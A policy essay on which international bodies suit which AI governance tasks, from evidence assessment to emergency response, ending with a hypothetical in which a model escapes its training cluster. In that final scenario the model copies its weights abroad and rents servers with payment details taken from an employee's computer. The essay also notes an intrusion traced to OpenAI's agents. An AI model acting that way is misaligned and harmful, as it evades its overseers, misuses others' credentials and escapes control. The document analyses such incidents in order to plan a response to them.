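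- evaluation of models before release by someone other than the developer
- limits on training or computing power, if governments decide that some systems are too dangerous to build
- verification that companies and states are keeping to those limits
- emergency response when a system is already out of control

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give a similar list in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It leaves out emergencies but includes developing frontier AI and giving more countries access to it. Access has more to do with AI's benefits than its dangers, but they suggest governments could offer it as a reward to states that accept strict safety rules.

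### What a suitable forum needs

A forum needs a legal mandate for its task, or its members will spend their time arguing about whether they should be doing it. It also needs people who understand AI systems and the participation of the states and companies whose behaviour has to change. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) observed that leading AI firms had joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN efforts, including the IGF, the same priority.

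Speed, confidentiality and enforcement power matter much more for some tasks than for others. The last criterion is legitimacy, meaning that people affected by a decision have reason to accept it even when they disagree.

These criteria often conflict. Broad participation makes a forum more legitimate but usually slower. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, whereas the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Broad participation can also weaken the rules. Negotiators made the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change less demanding so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left.

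Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier AI states could address urgent risks first, while broader bodies work on questions that need a lasting consensus. But countries left out at the start may be harder to bring in later. In an emergency there is no time to consult everyone, so legitimacy has to come from rules that people agreed on beforehand.

### When openness helps

Openness is useful in public debate because people who bear a risk can object without their government's permission, and outsiders can check published evidence and point out mistakes. The IGF has these advantages, and being open does it little harm because its participants aren't handling secrets.

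Verification is different because inspectors have to see what a company or state is hiding. Ho and colleagues warn that states may fear international inspections would reveal their secrets to adversaries. They also note that negotiating verification was difficult for chemical weapons and failed for biological weapons. Few governments would admit inspectors whose meetings anyone could attend, and publishing exactly how inspectors detect forbidden training runs might help people conceal them. Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring could allow close inspection of large training runs without exposing secrets, but both sides would still have to trust the monitoring software. An inspection body could publish its rules and conclusions, but probably not its evidence.

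In an emergency, an AI agent with Internet access could learn from an early announcement that people had found it. A company may also be slower to ask for help if its request will immediately become public. But secrecy also protects careless companies and can keep victims from recognising what happened to them. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The publicity may have helped, though the dates alone don't prove it. A sensible rule would allow secrecy during the hours or days it takes to contain the system and require publication afterwards.

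### One organisation or many

Governments could give most of these tasks to one organisation or divide them among many. Cihon and colleagues compare the two approaches using the history of trade, environmental and other institutions. One argument for a central organisation is that separate bodies can work against each other. For example, under a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, governments encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. They took decades to resolve the conflict.

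AI policy could develop a similar contradiction. DENIC reports that at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open, shared code. A body concerned with catastrophic risk might want companies to keep the weights of their most capable models closed.

A central organisation would also spare small countries the expense of attending many meetings. However, it would take a long time to create, give lobbyists a single target and might struggle to adapt. Cihon and colleagues thought a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation because it might block better efforts. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and proposed monitoring whether the bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps.

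As of late 2026, these bodies rarely contradict each other directly, partly because few of them make binding rules. But they coordinate poorly. The IGF, for example, delayed discussing liaisons with the UN AI Panel. Governments have filled some gaps, for instance by creating the panel, but there is no international system for verifying compliance with limits on AI.

Of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues described in 2023, the first, a commission to build scientific consensus, now exists as the UN AI Panel. They recommended that the commission inform policy without prescribing it, and warned that broad representation might make meaningful consensus harder. The panel's "minimum consensus" suggests this concern was justified. No one has created the second institution, an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

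They also proposed a partnership to spread access to advanced AI. China's new AI organisation has a related aim but concentrates on helping countries build their own systems. Their last proposal was a joint project for safety research. The closest equivalent is a network of national AI institutes, which governments agreed to create in 2024, but a network doesn't give researchers a shared laboratory or guaranteed access to companies' models.

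Other scholars have proposed AI versions of the UN's climate panel, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the European physics laboratory CERN, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many researchers consider copying any single institution inappropriate, and that several would combine features of different ones. Governments have ended up with something like this combination, though they didn't plan it as a whole.

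### Institutes, summits, the OECD and direct talks

Some of the most suitable forums are outside Internet governance. National AI institutes are government teams that study and test advanced systems. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. An institute can keep a company's secrets and employ specialists, so it is much better suited to testing than a public meeting. But it depends on the company for access unless a law requires the company to provide it, and other governments may not trust its results.

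AI summits are better at bringing powerful people together. Leaders can make political commitments there that their officials could not. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, and Elon Musk accepted invitations to the first summit, in Britain in 2023, and the declaration's 28 signatories included the United States and China, according to DENIC. The summits' weakness is that their priorities change from one to the next. The 2024 summit in Seoul concentrated on security, and the 2026 summit in New Delhi on development in poorer countries. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates will host the next two and may choose different priorities.

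The OECD offers more continuity. Its 2019 principles influenced European law and the first international treaty on AI, and its Global Partnership on AI grew from 15 members in 2020 to 47 by 2026. The OECD also manages the yearly reports that companies submit under a G7 code of conduct, which asks them to disclose incidents. Because the code is voluntary, not all relevant developers feel obliged to report, according to a Brookings analysis that DENIC cites. China isn't a member of the OECD, and many developing countries regard the partnership as a Western instrument. The OECD is therefore well suited to developing a common report form, but not to settling a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

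Direct talks between the United States and China include only the two governments with the most computing power. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials. The US kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom noted then that it was still unclear when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share.

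These details matter because officials who have never dealt with each other may not believe an alarming message. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before it is needed. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is one of the easier forms of cooperation because they could do it without showing each other the models.

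Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The UN's new AI bodies could not have negotiated this, because they deal only with civilian AI. However, Bessent said the restriction applies to "major" military actions, a word the two sides could interpret differently, and it does not cover a defence laboratory that automates AI research. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

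Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. China called the restrictions "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. In 2023, Ho and colleagues had listed export controls as the existing international effort to control what goes into AI. But these controls hold back only one competitor. They may also make a mutual limit harder to negotiate, since China would have reason to suspect that any American proposal for restraint was meant to preserve an American lead.

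### Tasks and forums compared

The table judges forums on the powers they have now, except where it says that a suitable one doesn't exist.

| Task | Best suited, and why | Could help, and how | Poorly suited, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | UN AI Panel: its mandate covers all civilian AI, and its experts come from many countries | National AI institutes, by testing systems that the panel can only read about | ICANN: its specialists work on domain names |
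| Public debate | IGF: anyone may take part, and governments have little to fear from a discussion that binds nobody | Global Dialogue, which more governments attend, although individuals can't attend on their own behalf | US-China talks: the public is not in the room |
| Incident reporting | National governments: they can make companies report and keep details confidential | OECD, with common forms; US-China channel, for incidents that could cause a crisis | IGF: it meets once a year and can't require a report |
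| Standards for agents | IETF, with the W3C for browsers: their engineers write the protocols that agents would use | ITU, through its work on agents' identities and its links with governments | AI summits: leaders don't have time to work out protocols |
| Evaluation before release | National AI institutes: they can combine specialist staff with confidential access | US-China talks and the OECD, by comparing methods | UN AI Panel: it has no right to see an unreleased model |
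| Limits on training or computing power | US-China talks: an agreement would cover most of the world's largest AI clusters, though neither side has shown much interest | AI summits, by obtaining public commitments from other states and companies | ITU: its recommendations are voluntary, and its mandate concerns telecommunications |
| Verification | None at present; a small inspection agency would fit best because it could protect secrets and specialise | National AI institutes, by developing tests that reveal little about a model | IGF: open meetings can't handle secret evidence |
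| Emergency response | Developers, hosting companies and national cybersecurity agencies: they can reach the machines or the people who control them | US-China channel, by preventing a misunderstanding; domain registrars, if an agent uses a name for an attack | UN AI Panel and Global Dialogue: their yearly schedules are far too slow |

Internet governance bodies are the first choice for two of the eight tasks, debate and standards. They have a limited role in emergencies, even though a runaway agent would probably need the Internet, because the companies running servers and networks already have the technical means to disconnect a machine and can usually do so under their own contracts. These companies don't need ICANN's permission or an IETF standard.

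### A model copied to servers in three countries

Suppose a developer in California discovers that a model has copied itself out of a training cluster. The developer's logs show that the copies went to rented servers in Germany, Malaysia and China. The model had opened accounts with payment details it found on an employee's computer. So far it hasn't attacked anyone. This is more serious than the Hugging Face break-in in one respect, because OpenAI's agents never copied themselves out of the company's infrastructure.

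The developer's engineers can at once disconnect the cluster, cancel the passwords and payment card, and save the logs. Cancelling the card won't stop the copies immediately, since a hosting company may not notice until the next bill.

Internet operators become involved within the first hour. The engineers have three network addresses and need to know who runs the machines using them. Regional address registries publish records of which organisation holds each block of addresses and whom to contact about abuse. In Malaysia, the record leads to a wholesaler, which has to find out which of its customers rented out the server. An accurate contact record could save more time here than a sophisticated protocol for agents.

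The hosting companies can do the most within hours. Each can disconnect its server while preserving the disk for investigators. Ideally, all three would do so at the same time, because a copy that detected that another had gone offline might try to move. The developer therefore has good reason to delay a public announcement, but not to delay telling the companies and authorities that need to act. If a host doesn't respond, the network that connects it to the Internet could block the server's address, though this might also cut off other customers who share it.

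The German host recognises the developer and disconnects the server that afternoon. The Malaysian company suspects a hoax, so the developer asks US officials to contact Malaysia's cybersecurity agency, which can vouch for the request. UN members have agreed on norms for cooperating on cyber incidents, and a UN mechanism to implement them began work in March 2026, as Joanna Kulesza explains in CircleID. The norms are voluntary, but Malaysian officials could cite them as a reason to help quickly.

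To get the Chinese server disconnected, the developer has to tell a Chinese company where to find the weights of an advanced American model. The company, or its government, could copy them before switching the machine off. US officials who have tried to keep advanced chips out of China may be reluctant to risk this, even while the model is running there without anyone's control. They could ask China to return or destroy the disk, but they could not reliably check that nobody had copied it.

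They also have to decide whether the incident belongs on the US-China channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to Internet resources in either country. This model rented its server, so lawyers could dispute whether its access was unauthorised. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, which hasn't occurred. Under either threshold, officials could still be deciding whether to call during the hours when a call would be most useful. A clearer rule would require notice whenever a model was running in the other country outside its developer's control, even if it had caused no harm.

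China might otherwise find the copy on its own and mistake it for an American cyberattack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and an early call could help China tell which had happened. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a system, US officials might learn of the escape too late to warn anyone.

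Existing reporting deadlines are too long for this emergency. The European Union's code of practice gives signatories up to five days to file an initial report when a model copies its weights out of the company's systems. California's Senate Bill 53 generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control incident also requires death or injury, so a copy that had harmed nobody might not qualify. The law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A responsible company would call the authorities in all the affected countries on the first day, without waiting to settle its legal position.

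If the copies were receiving commands through a domain name, a registrar might be able to suspend the name under the rules against botnets. The registrar should wait until the hosts are ready, because a suspension would warn the copies.

Even after all three servers are offline, nobody can be sure there isn't a fourth. A large model needs expensive chips, which limits which companies might be running it, but a copy could have used another firm's servers to hide its route. The developer should then publish technical signs of the copies, such as file sizes and traffic patterns, so that hosting companies everywhere can check their own machines. The IETF could spend the following months improving contact records and ways to revoke agents' permissions, and the UN AI Panel could assess what the escape revealed about other models. The IGF could ask people in Malaysia whether they should have heard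 about the escape sooner.
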